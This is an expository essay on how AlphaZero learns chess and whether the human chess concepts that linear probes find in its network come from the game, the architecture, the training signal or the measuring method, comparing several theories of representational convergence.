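# AlphaZero's Chess Knowledge and Human Concepts: What Comes from the Game and What from the Network

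## How AlphaZero learns chess and what a shared concept is

AlphaZero, a program that the artificial-intelligence company DeepMind presented in 2017, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It learned each game by playing against itself, without studying any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

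Chess players describe positions with concepts such as material, king safety, passed pawns and the bishop pair. Researchers found that they could read many of these concepts from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, although nobody had put them there. One explanation is that playing chess well requires such concepts. If so, the structure of a problem at least partly determines the concepts of whatever learns to solve it. But some of the agreement could also come from the network's design, its training signal, or the researchers' decision to look for human concepts.

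### The training loop

AlphaZero's neural network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. It takes in a chess position $s$ and puts out two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$, the output of the "policy head", gives a probability for every possible next move, and $v$, the output of the "value head", is the expected result of the game, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Training starts from random parameters, so at first the network gives all moves about the same probability and its evaluations are meaningless.

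AlphaZero does not simply play the network's favourite move. It first looks ahead with a Monte Carlo tree search, which in training consists of 800 simulations per move. Each simulation walks from the current position down a tree of possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule for choosing a branch in their account of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor whose search AlphaZero took over. At every step the search picks the move $a$ with the largest value of

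$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, $P$ is the probability the network gives the move, $N$ counts the visits so far, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The search therefore begins with moves that the network gives a high probability and shifts towards moves with high average evaluations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and that evaluation updates the averages along the path. At the end, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new distribution, π, from which AlphaZero draws its move.

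When the game is over, the rules supply the result $z$: −1, 0 or +1. Every position that enters training then comes with two targets, the search's probabilities and the final result, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the parameters small (its $c$ is a different constant from the one in the search rule). As an invented example, suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search finds that the move wins a pawn and uses 400 of its 800 simulations on it. The target is now 50 per cent, and the update moves the network's probability towards it. The next search starts from a better guess, so it wastes fewer simulations and produces a better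 target.

The only facts about chess that enter this loop are the rules and the results. When the network is random, the averages in the search are informative only where a simulation reaches checkmate or a draw, because there the rules give a true score. Everything else the network learns about a position has to propagate back from the ends of games. Training the chess version took 44 million games and 700,000 parameter updates. To study this process, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, ran a similar training for a million updates, and the first million positions in their training buffer came from completely random games.

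### What people supplied

DeepMind called this learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. People did supply a fair amount, though.

AlphaZero's developers supplied the rules, which the search uses to generate the position after each move. They also chose to represent the input as a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 numbers. For each position, twelve grids mark the squares of each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and two record repetitions. The network receives these fourteen grids for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112. The other seven grids hold the colour to move, the move count, four castling rights and the counter for the fifty-move rule. The grids always show the board from the side of the player whose turn it is.

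The network represents moves as 73 grids, with one number per starting square: 56 grids for queen-like moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight for knight moves and nine for promotions to a piece other than a queen. That gives 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program removes the illegal ones. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves. Training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost identical, so the choice of format probably matters little for strength.

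The network is a stack of 20 layers, nearly all of them residual blocks, which add their output to their input. The blocks use convolution, which updates each square from its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. Each layer holds 8×8×256 = 16,384 activations, the numbers the layer computes for a given position. The AlphaGo Zero team took this design and its training settings from image recognition and tuned the search settings automatically for Go. AlphaZero used the same search settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random noise that encourages exploration.

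AlphaZero learned chess without human games, an opening book, a table of solved endgames or an evaluation function written by people. Stockfish in 2016 had such a function, which scored a position by adding up handwritten features, including material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and the bishop pair.

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks "blank slate" is the wrong description. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he writes cognition as a function $f(a, r, k, e)$ of innate algorithms, innate formats of representation, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would set $r$ and $k$ to zero and $a$ close to zero. AlphaZero has tree search as a built-in algorithm, and the board and the rules as built-in representations. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had neither tree search nor game rules, and Marcus infers that the Go and chess programs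 owe part of their strength to the added structure. His argument relies on an untested guess that the Atari system would have failed at Go, but DeepMind's own results also support his conclusion. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same fixed set of Go games. Using residual blocks instead of plain convolutional layers added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Merging the policy and value networks into one added roughly another 600.

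Marcus is right that the design contributes a lot, but he does not show, or set out to show, that anyone built in the concepts. The supplied knowledge includes knights and castling rights, but not king safety. The open question is whether the design tilts learning towards some concepts and away from others. An architectural prior is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the network's design, before any training. Convolution favours local patterns that mean the same thing wherever they occur. Silver and colleagues noted that this suits Go better than chess, where a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Later engines have moved away from convolution. According to *Chessformer* (2026), the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero gained over 100 Elo points from a transformer design, in which every square can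 draw information directly from every other.

### Concepts and linear probes

A concept needs a definition that a computer can check, so McGrath and colleagues define it as any function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, "the side to move has two bishops" returns 1 if true and 0 if false. Mobility returns a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Most of their broad evaluative concepts are the hand-written terms of Stockfish 8, and they added 116 more specific ones, such as forks and pins.

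This definition is broad enough to include quantities of no interest to anyone, such as the number of pieces on squares whose coordinates add up to a prime. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) use a stricter definition in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, their study of an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They define a concept as a useful pattern that generalises across positions, and understanding a concept as both recognising it and exploiting it in play.

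To find out whether a network's activations carry a concept, researchers use a linear probe, a tool that Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A probe is a weighted sum of the activations $\mathbf{z}$ at one layer:

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z} + b$$

The researcher records the activations for many positions, computes the concept's true value for each, and fits the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ so that the sum comes as close as possible to the true values. The network itself stays fixed. Imagine a layer with only three activations and a king-safety score as the concept, and suppose the fitting has produced the weights 2, −1 and 0 and the constant 0.5. On four new positions, with made-up numbers throughout:

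| Position | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Probe: $2z_1 - z_2 + 0.5$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −1 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 | −2.0 | −3 |

The squared errors add up to 1.5. Guessing the average true score, 0, every time would give a total of 20. The usual measure of fit is $r^2 = 1 - 1.5/20 = 0.925$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. In the real network, the prediction uses a weighted sum of 16,384 activations, and McGrath and colleagues add a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero.

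The probe is limited to a weighted sum because the input already contains the complete position. Every chess concept is a function of the position, so a powerful enough decoder could compute any of them from the raw board, and its success would reveal nothing about AlphaZero. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A strong decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects. A weak probe succeeds only if the network has already done most of the computation. To check this, McGrath and colleagues also fit probes to the raw input and to random numbers. The Hex study scrambles the cells of each board in a consistent way, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns, and counts only the accuracy that a probe gains over the scrambled version.

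### Four grades of convergence

Convergence means that different learners arrive at the same concepts. Even if we have an excellent probe for king safety, "AlphaZero shares this concept with human players" could mean any of four things.

The weakest is that the concept is decodable: a probe can read it from the activations better than from the controls. The calculation in the toy example didn't involve the network's output, so the rest of the network might not use the combination $2z_1 - z_2$ at all.

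A stronger claim is that the network uses the concept, so that its moves or evaluations depend on it. Lovering and colleagues test this through behaviour, with Hex boards on which the agent wins if it correctly answers an attack on a known pattern and loses otherwise. They note that passing is necessary but not sufficient, since an agent may find the right reply for some other reason. A more direct test is to alter the activations and see how the output changes. The results can differ sharply from a probe's, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows for an image network that counts objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from parts of the network that no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, swapping activations flipped the answer even though probes found little information about the count there. In chess, it is hard to change one concept in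 a position without changing others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing its own king to check, which cannot be made safe from capture without changing other concepts too. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may push the network into states that never occur in play.

Two players can also use the same concept but weigh it differently. To study whether the network weighs concepts as humans do, McGrath and colleagues predict the value head's output from a weighted sum of human concepts. The fitted weights show roughly how many pawns a queen is worth to AlphaZero, or how much king safety counts relative to mobility.

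The hardest claim to establish is that the network divides chess into the same concepts as humans do. Where a player has the single idea of a weak king, a network might have five unrelated features, or one feature that mixes king safety with control of the centre. A probe for king safety could score well in both cases, because the researcher who trains it supplies the human category. Testing the claim requires methods that don't start from a list of concepts, such as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into many features, with only a few active at once. A person still has to name those features, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such labels may reflect the subjective choices of whoever assigns them.

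These grades are not strictly ordered. The counting network shows that part of a network can affect the output even when a probe detects little in it, so a failed probe does not prove that a concept is missing.

### Four sources of a learned concept

Suppose the evidence for king safety is good at every grade. The concept could still owe its presence to four different things.

The rules of the game are the most interesting possible source of shared concepts. Chess ends with checkmate, so any strong player, human or network, has to keep track of danger to the king. A concept that comes from the rules should still appear if the network is changed, but should shift if the rules are changed.

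The training signal and the positions seen in training are separate influences on what the network learns, even though in self-play both come from the game. AlphaZero's network learns to guide a search of 800 simulations, so what it needs to learn depends on what the search doesn't work out. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because its search plays the exchange out first. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network has to look ahead a little. Go provides a cleaner comparison because Silver and colleagues trained the same architecture once on human games and once by self-play, and the two networks learned different things. The one trained on human games predicted expert moves better, but the self-play program beat it within a day of training.

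The architecture and the input encoding also shape the network's concepts. It takes several layers of 3×3 convolutions to carry a bishop's influence along a diagonal, which affects where in the network a long-range threat can be represented, and perhaps whether it is represented at all. The encoding supplies some categories directly. Each side's knights have their own grid, so the network doesn't have to learn that knights are a kind of piece.

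The measuring method is the easiest source to overlook. Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that researchers have to define in advance what a probe should detect, so probing is mainly useful where they already have expectations. McGrath and colleagues also took their test positions from human games. They suspect that their probes do badly on pawn concepts partly because the fitting procedure penalizes the number of weights, and a concept involving many pawns needs many weights. The opposite error also occurs. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted without such a penalty decoded a variable from a small transformer along directions that the network did not use.

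Retraining AlphaZero from a different random start does little to separate these sources, because the rules, training signal, architecture and probes stay the same. McGrath and colleagues did this and found that the concepts developed in much the same way, which rules out luck as the explanation.

Human chess knowledge is not a neutral standard either. Silver and colleagues describe human Go knowledge as distilled from millions of games into patterns, proverbs and books, and chess theory grew in a similar way. People need ideas short enough to teach and to remember at the board. A network with 16,384 activations per layer is much less constrained in this way, so a human concept that AlphaZero lacks may be more an aid to memory than a fact about chess. McGrath and colleagues count engine analysis among the influences on recent human play. If a present-day grandmaster and AlphaZero agree about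 a position, the grandmaster may have learned the idea from an engine, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the game than a match between AlphaZero and a textbook from before computers.

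## Theories of why different learners would form the same concepts

Several general theories try to explain why separate learners might form the same concepts. Most were written with physics, vision or language in mind rather than chess. They differ on whether the agreement comes from the structure of the world, the pressures on large networks, or the similar circumstances of the learners. Other researchers doubt that learners agree as much as they seem to.

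### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, holds that a good summary of a system keeps the information that is relevant far away and drops the rest. For someone standing a few feet from a rotating gear, for example, the speed at which it turns matters, but almost none of the jitter of its atoms does. A wide range of learners, human and artificial, should therefore settle on roughly the same summaries.

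The argument starts from the fact that physical interactions are local. Information reaches distant places through many intermediate steps, and each step adds noise, which chaos amplifies. Information that survives must have been passed along almost without error, so it is present in many places along the way. For example, you can estimate the gear's speed from any small patch of it, but you can't learn a particular atom's velocity from a distant patch. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" makes this precise for a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the start of the chain cannot increase from one variable to the next or fall below zero, so it levels off. In the limit, only perfectly conserved information is left.

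*Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023), a summary and critique of this work, separates two claims. The "universality hypothesis" is that many learners arrive at similar abstractions. The "redundant information hypothesis" is that these abstractions are functions of information that a system carries in many places at once. Universality could be true even if redundancy is the wrong way to describe the abstractions.

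Universality also requires learners to divide the information into the same concepts. One learner could track a gear's speed and temperature separately, while another could track only a weighted sum of the two. Wentworth's hypothesis implies that hardly any learner uses the weighted sum. In chess, this would rule out a network whose basic feature is a blend of king safety and control of the centre.

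### Natural latents, with an example

A latent is a quantity that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ "natural" over two parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Mediation:}\quad P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

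Mediation means that once you know the latent, knowing one part gives you no more information about the other. Redundancy means that you can work out the latent from either part alone.

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it in two batches of eleven. The first flip has a 50 per cent chance of being heads. If it is heads, the chance that the next flip is also heads rises to 82 per cent, so the flips carry information about each other. But if you already know which coin was drawn, earlier flips don't help you predict later ones. This condition is called mediation. The majority result of either batch also identifies the coin, with an error about three times in 10,000, so redundancy holds to a good approximation. The identity of the coin is therefore an approximate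 natural latent of the two batches. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* makes the same point with a biased die and two batches of 1,000 rolls.

Other summaries of the flips fail one condition or the other. The complete list of the first eleven results satisfies mediation trivially, because once you have the list, the second batch adds no information about it, but you can't recover the list from the second batch. A constant, such as the number 7, can be recovered from anything, but it doesn't explain why the two batches resemble each other.

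*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a weaker form of redundancy, used in earlier work on natural latents, which only requires that the latent can be recovered when any one part is left out. For example, you can estimate a die's bias nearly as well from 999 rolls as from 1,000. If each of the 22 flips in the coin example is a separate part, the weaker condition holds because any 21 flips identify the coin, but the stronger one fails because a single flip points to the wrong coin one time in ten.

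These conditions matter because of a theorem about translation. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy, then Bob's latent determines it. Bob's latent must contain all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, and this includes Alice's latent because she can compute it from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone.

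Conversely, only natural latents carry this guarantee. Bob can use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to cover every choice Bob could make, Alice must be able to compute her latent from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. The results still hold when the conditions are satisfied only up to small errors.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from either part alone and the two parts are independent given its value. It is far from clear that king safety meets this condition. If the parts are regions of the board, the danger may depend on both a queen on one wing and a missing pawn on the other, so neither region alone is enough to determine it. Successive positions of a game look more promising as parts,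 because pawn structure changes slowly and is often much the same a few moves later.

### The critique, and why AlphaZero counts as evidence

Jenner and colleagues object that the theory accounts for information but not for how hard it is to extract. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A message scrambled with one still contains all the information, but a reader has no practical way to recover it. Similarly, Bob's latent could determine Alice's even if Bob could never work hers out. The raw chess board is a milder case, since it determines every chess concept without making them easy to read.

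They also show that redundancy depends on how one describes the system. If two particles are always on the same side of zero, either particle's position reveals which side. But physicists also describe pairs of particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The redundancy then disappears, because only the centre of mass reveals the side.

The theorems also have gaps. The telephone theorem concerns the limit of infinite distance, but at a great enough distance, such as from another galaxy, even a gear's speed is an irrelevant detail. As of 2023, no one had proved that real learners converge or that their abstractions form a discrete set. No one had run major experiments either, although Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim.

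Wentworth accepted most of this but disagreed about the choice of variables. He replied that because physical interactions are local, there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the universe, and that how one describes each local patch makes no difference. His critics remained doubtful, since a centre of mass is a reasonable variable and depends on particles far apart. He had run some simple experiments on networks for handwritten digits, but his priority was to find the right theory rather than to produce a defensible proof. The 2025 theorems include error bounds for finite systems, which answers the complaint about infinite limits. They still assume that both learners divide the world into the same parts, and they still ignore how hard it is to translate between the learners' concepts.

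AlphaZero is used in this debate as an example of universality. Jenner and colleagues cite the human chess concepts found in it as evidence for natural abstractions, along with people's ability to learn a concept from one or two examples. AlphaZero is an appealing example because it never saw a human game, whereas a network trained on human text may have copied its concepts from people.

However, this evidence barely tests Wentworth's explanation. McGrath and colleagues did not test whether any of the concepts they probed for satisfies mediation or redundancy. Chess also lacks the mechanisms that are supposed to make physical details irrelevant, since its rules are deterministic and its board is fully visible. One pawn on the far side of the board can decide the game twenty moves later. Players still need summaries because they cannot calculate to the end of the game. AlphaZero is thus decent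 evidence that strong learners can arrive at similar summaries, but much weaker evidence that those summaries consist of redundant information.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as large language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models, even though language models learn from text and vision models from images. They hypothesize that networks trained on either converge on a model of the reality behind both. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the objects outside. Text and images correspond to the shadows.

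"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three pressures that would lead different networks to form the same representations. The first is the number of tasks. Many representations are good enough for a program that only has to count the pieces on a board, but far fewer also let it predict the next move and the winner, and each further task rules out more. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to come close to it, whereas two small networks may fall short in different ways. The third is a preference for simplicity. Training tends to find simple representations among those that fit the data, and the paper predicts that this preference grows with network size.

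Some mathematical results support convergence. In their review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite a proof for deep linear networks, and results showing that networks at the global optimum of their training objective have matching representations if the data come from a suitable process. Real networks may not reach a global optimum, and nobody knows in general whether real data meet the assumptions. Simon and colleagues also report a 2026 finding by Gröger and colleagues that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how similarity is measured.

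The argument from many tasks is hard to apply to AlphaZero, because each network learns only one game. Chess could itself count as many tasks, though, since a single network has to handle attacks, endgames and closed positions, which require different skills. The argument from simplicity has a more serious problem, because what counts as simple depends on the operations a network has available. A bishop's long diagonal, for example, is harder to represent for a convolutional network than for a transformer. Two architectures that are both biased toward simple solutions can therefore learn different ones, unless the data allow only one solution.

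### The Umwelt representation hypothesis

Biologists use the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a given species perceives it. A bee cannot see red, but it sees ultraviolet light, which reveals information about flowers. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to neural networks, whose architecture, training data and objective take the place of sense organs, habitat and needs. They call all these factors ecological constraints. Their hypothesis is that two learners form similar representations to the extent that their constraints overlap. Some learners will therefore share some representations, but there is no single best model of the world for all learners to approach.

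The disagreement with Huh and colleagues is mainly about how to interpret differences between representations. If all good representations are alike, a difference is a kind of error and should shrink as learners improve, but if representations are adaptations, differences should follow a pattern and persist. Bosch and colleagues argue that the evidence favours the second view. Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of photoreceptor where humans have three. Conventionally trained image networks rely more on texture than people do, while people rely more on overall shape. Better performance does not necessarily make a network's representations more like the brain's.

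One explanation for the similarities that researchers find is narrow sampling. Most of the networks they compare learned from photographs that people took, with labels that people chose, and their designs borrow from human vision. To find out how far the similarity extends, researchers would have to compare networks with much more varied data and designs.

This is a good objection to the existing comparisons, but the case for the Umwelt hypothesis also has weaknesses. The animal examples don't refute Huh and colleagues, whose claim concerns learners with ample capacity and data. Bosch and colleagues lean towards the view that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not acquire human representations, but they offer no experiment to support it. They also count differences between networks with different random starts as systematic, but a random start is not an ecological constraint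 in any ordinary sense, so these differences give their theory little support. And they allow that a few representations may be universal, since vision, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. Such a long list of possible constraints can explain almost any mixture of similarity and difference after the fact, so the hypothesis is informative only if someone specifies beforehand which constraint should produce which difference.

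This is feasible in chess. AlphaZero and a grandmaster play by the same rules for the same goal, so they should share the concepts that those rules make useful. They differ in memory and in how many positions they examine, so their concepts should differ where a human concept mainly serves to save effort. Much of the objection about sampling does not apply to AlphaZero, because it did not learn from human games. Some of it still applies, because people invented and refined chess for players like themselves.

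### Equal behaviour with different insides

Under all these theories, good performance is a sign of good concepts. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) question this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They used networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. A small network produces each image by taking in the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. The researchers then trained other networks to produce the same images, using conventional gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error.

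The networks produced nearly identical outputs but were organised differently inside. In the network bred to produce a picture of a skull, changing a single parameter could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest of the face intact. Similar changes to the conventionally trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a face. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because something that should be one idea, such as the symmetry of the face, exists in disconnected pieces, and entangled because unrelated parts of the picture depend on the same parameters.

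A chess network could be fractured in the same way, with unrelated mechanisms for king safety after kingside and queenside castling, and a linear probe would not reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns what information a latent contains, not how a network organizes that information.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to AlphaZero. A network that has to draw only one skull gains nothing from a reusable representation of symmetry, whereas AlphaZero could save a lot of capacity by reusing one mechanism for king safety across many positions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large networks have the same problem, but the skull result does not establish this. There is separate evidence that equally skilled networks can differ internally. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), whose results Jenner and colleagues cite, trained networks on a task from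 abstract algebra. The networks differed in which representations they learned and in what order, even when they had the same architecture and received the data in the same order.

### What each theory implies for chess

None of these theories is specifically about chess, so the table works out what each implies for a strong program like AlphaZero. Changing the architecture tests them better than changing the random seed, because Wentworth and Huh would expect the concepts to stay the same, while Bosch would expect some of them to change in a predictable way. Every theory allows for new concepts if the rules change, so a test that changes the rules has to compare which concepts change. To test the fractured view, researchers have to examine how a network organises a concept, because its play and probe scores may be the same whether or not the concept is fractured.

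| Change | Natural abstractions | Platonic representation | Umwelt | Fractured representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Same concepts | Same representation, more closely so in larger and stronger networks | Mostly the same, because the constraints are the same | Same play, possibly with a different internal organisation |
| Architecture | Same concepts if the network is capable enough; their layout may differ | Differences shrink as networks grow and improve | Lasting differences that match the design, for example in long-range threats | Equal strength is no evidence of equal organisation |
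| Rules | Concepts change where different information becomes relevant to later play | A different game to model, so a different representation; features common to both games remain | Concepts change where the demands change and stay where they overlap | A concept in several pieces may adapt in some situations and not in others |
| Training data | Same concepts if the data show the same regularities; a missing concept is easy to learn once it becomes relevant | Differences shrink as the data become broader | Lasting differences between, say, human games and self-play | The path of training can change the organisation even if the final skill is equal |

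## Human chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

Most of the evidence about AlphaZero's chess concepts comes from one project by McGrath and colleagues, a group from DeepMind, Google and Harvard that included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They released their results in 2021 and published a revised version in *PNAS* in 2022. They tried to detect a long list of human concepts in every layer of the network, at many points in training, and succeeded with a large share of them. What this success shows depends on the controls and on where the list of concepts came from.

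### The concepts and the positions

The broad concepts include Stockfish 8's terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. Another term, "imbalance", adjusts the material count for how particular pieces work together. Stockfish combines its terms into a total score, which the group also used. A score of 0.25 means a slight advantage for White, and −1.48 means a large one for Black.

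The 116 concepts that the group wrote themselves are narrower. Many are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the side to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or has a pawn pinned to its king, and whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move.

The positions came from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. The group picked 100,000 games at random, computed the concepts and AlphaZero's activations for every position in them, and removed duplicates. For a concept with a continuous score, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions, used 30,000 more to choose its settings, and tested it on another 30,000. For a yes-or-no concept, they balanced the yes and no positions, because otherwise a probe could score well on a rare event like a mate threat by always predicting no. They had less data for rare concepts, but always at least 50,363 training positions.

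### Probes, scores and controls

For the activations $\mathbf{z}_d$ at layer $d$, the weights $\mathbf{w}$ of the probe $g_{\mathbf{w}}$ are the ones that minimise

$$L\big(g_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{z}_d),\, c(\mathbf{z}_0)\big) + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert_1$$

Here $c(\mathbf{z}_0)$ is the concept's true value for the position $\mathbf{z}_0$, $L$ is the average squared error, and the last term is the sum of the weights' sizes times a constant λ. Setting a weight of size 0.2 to zero lowers the last term by 0.2λ, so the fit keeps that weight only if it reduces the error by more than 0.2λ. Most weights don't reduce the error enough and are set to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also converts its weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1, and anything above one half counts as a yes. McGrath and colleagues fitted a new probe for every combination of concept, layer and training checkpoint.

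The group scored probes for continuous concepts by $r^2$. For yes-or-no concepts, it rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time therefore scores 0.8.

A higher score means, in a precise sense, more progress towards computing the concept. The board already contains all the information, so a layer can only make it easier to extract. Predictive V-information measures only the information that a limited observer can extract. For an observer who can only take weighted sums, it is proportional to the $r^2$ of the best weighted sum. So if $r^2$ rises from one layer to the next, the network has done part of the work of computing the concept. Jenner and colleagues found this kind of measure missing from the theory of natural abstractions.

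The group compared these scores with those of probes on the raw input and on the untrained network, whose parameters are random. If a score is higher than both, the difference must come from what the network learned.

The researchers also fitted probes to random labels, and these scored zero everywhere. This result makes a leak between the training and test data unlikely, but it doesn't show that the network, rather than the probe, computes the concepts. The labels of the test positions were random too, so no probe could have predicted them, however powerful it was. The comparisons with the raw input and the untrained network are much better evidence of where the concepts are computed.

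### What appears, when and at what depth

For each concept, the group plotted the probe's score against training step and layer. The table gives the results most relevant here.

| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | $r^2$ above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards after 64,000 training steps |
| Opponent can give mate in one | Score keeps rising through the later layers |
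| Stockfish's threats and imbalance terms | Scores peak early and fade in the later layers |
| Piece counts | Readable from the raw input and at every training step |
| Several pawn concepts | Barely readable |

An $r^2$ of 0.75 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, with the probe's typical error half the typical spread of the scores. This close match is not very surprising, because AlphaZero trains its network to predict who will win, and Stockfish's total score also estimates who is winning. The narrower concepts are better evidence that the network has learned human concepts, since its training targets contain nothing about checks or pins.

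Many of the plots have the same shape. The score stays low at every layer until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3 per cent of the way through training. After that it climbs steeply over the early layers, then levels off, typically after layer 10. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network finishes computing these concepts about halfway through its layers, and that the later layers either choose moves or compute something that isn't on the list. The plots for a second random start look similar, but Nenad Tomašev, a member of the group, told the chess journalist Doggers in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that there is some stability across training runs but that it is "by no means absolute".

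A commenter on the LessWrong forum asked about the work of McGrath and colleagues whether AlphaZero's play improves in jumps, for example on puzzles that require one particular concept, as it should if the network acquires concepts in steps. The group did let different checkpoints play each other, and the network from training step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000. This is a large gain in strength at about the right time, but nothing ties it to any one concept. Puzzles sorted by concept would be a better test.

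The low scores for pawn concepts may only reflect the penalty on weights, but the results for threats and imbalance are more interesting. The match between Stockfish's threats term and AlphaZero's activations improves early in training, then gets worse as AlphaZero becomes stronger. Stockfish's material score also becomes harder to read from the later layers after 100,000 steps. Imbalance can be read from the early layers but not from the last one before the outputs. This fits the group's finding that imbalance received almost no weight when they predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from a weighted sum of Stockfish's terms. Doggers connects this with *Game Changer* (2019), in which Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already concluded that AlphaZero treats unequal material differently from Stockfish 8.

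The fading has at least two possible explanations. AlphaZero may have replaced Stockfish's formula with something better, which would mean the formula was a useful approximation for a weak player but never necessary for good chess. Or the later layers may still carry the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The probes alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but imbalance has near-zero weight in the evaluations, which makes the first somewhat more likely for that term.

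### Positions where Black is about to lose a queen

For Stockfish's total score, McGrath and colleagues took the most accurate probe, at layer 10 after a million training steps, and examined the 0.05 per cent of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 of the 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

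When Black's queen has just taken White's queen and White can take back, White is behind by a queen, worth about nine pawns, until the recapture levels the material. Stockfish's evaluation function scores the board as it stands, so it gives Black a huge advantage. The probe's score is more favourable to White than Stockfish's, as if White had already recaptured.

The group attributes this to a difference in search. Stockfish plays exchanges out before it evaluates, whereas AlphaZero's simulations can stop halfway through an exchange, so training rewards a network whose evaluation accounts for the recapture.

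If this is right, the concepts a network learns depend on the search around it as well as on the game. Stockfish and AlphaZero play the same game, but AlphaZero's search makes the quantity useful inside its network closer to "material after the exchange" than to "material on the board". A learner with AlphaZero's architecture but Stockfish's search might have no use for the look-ahead.

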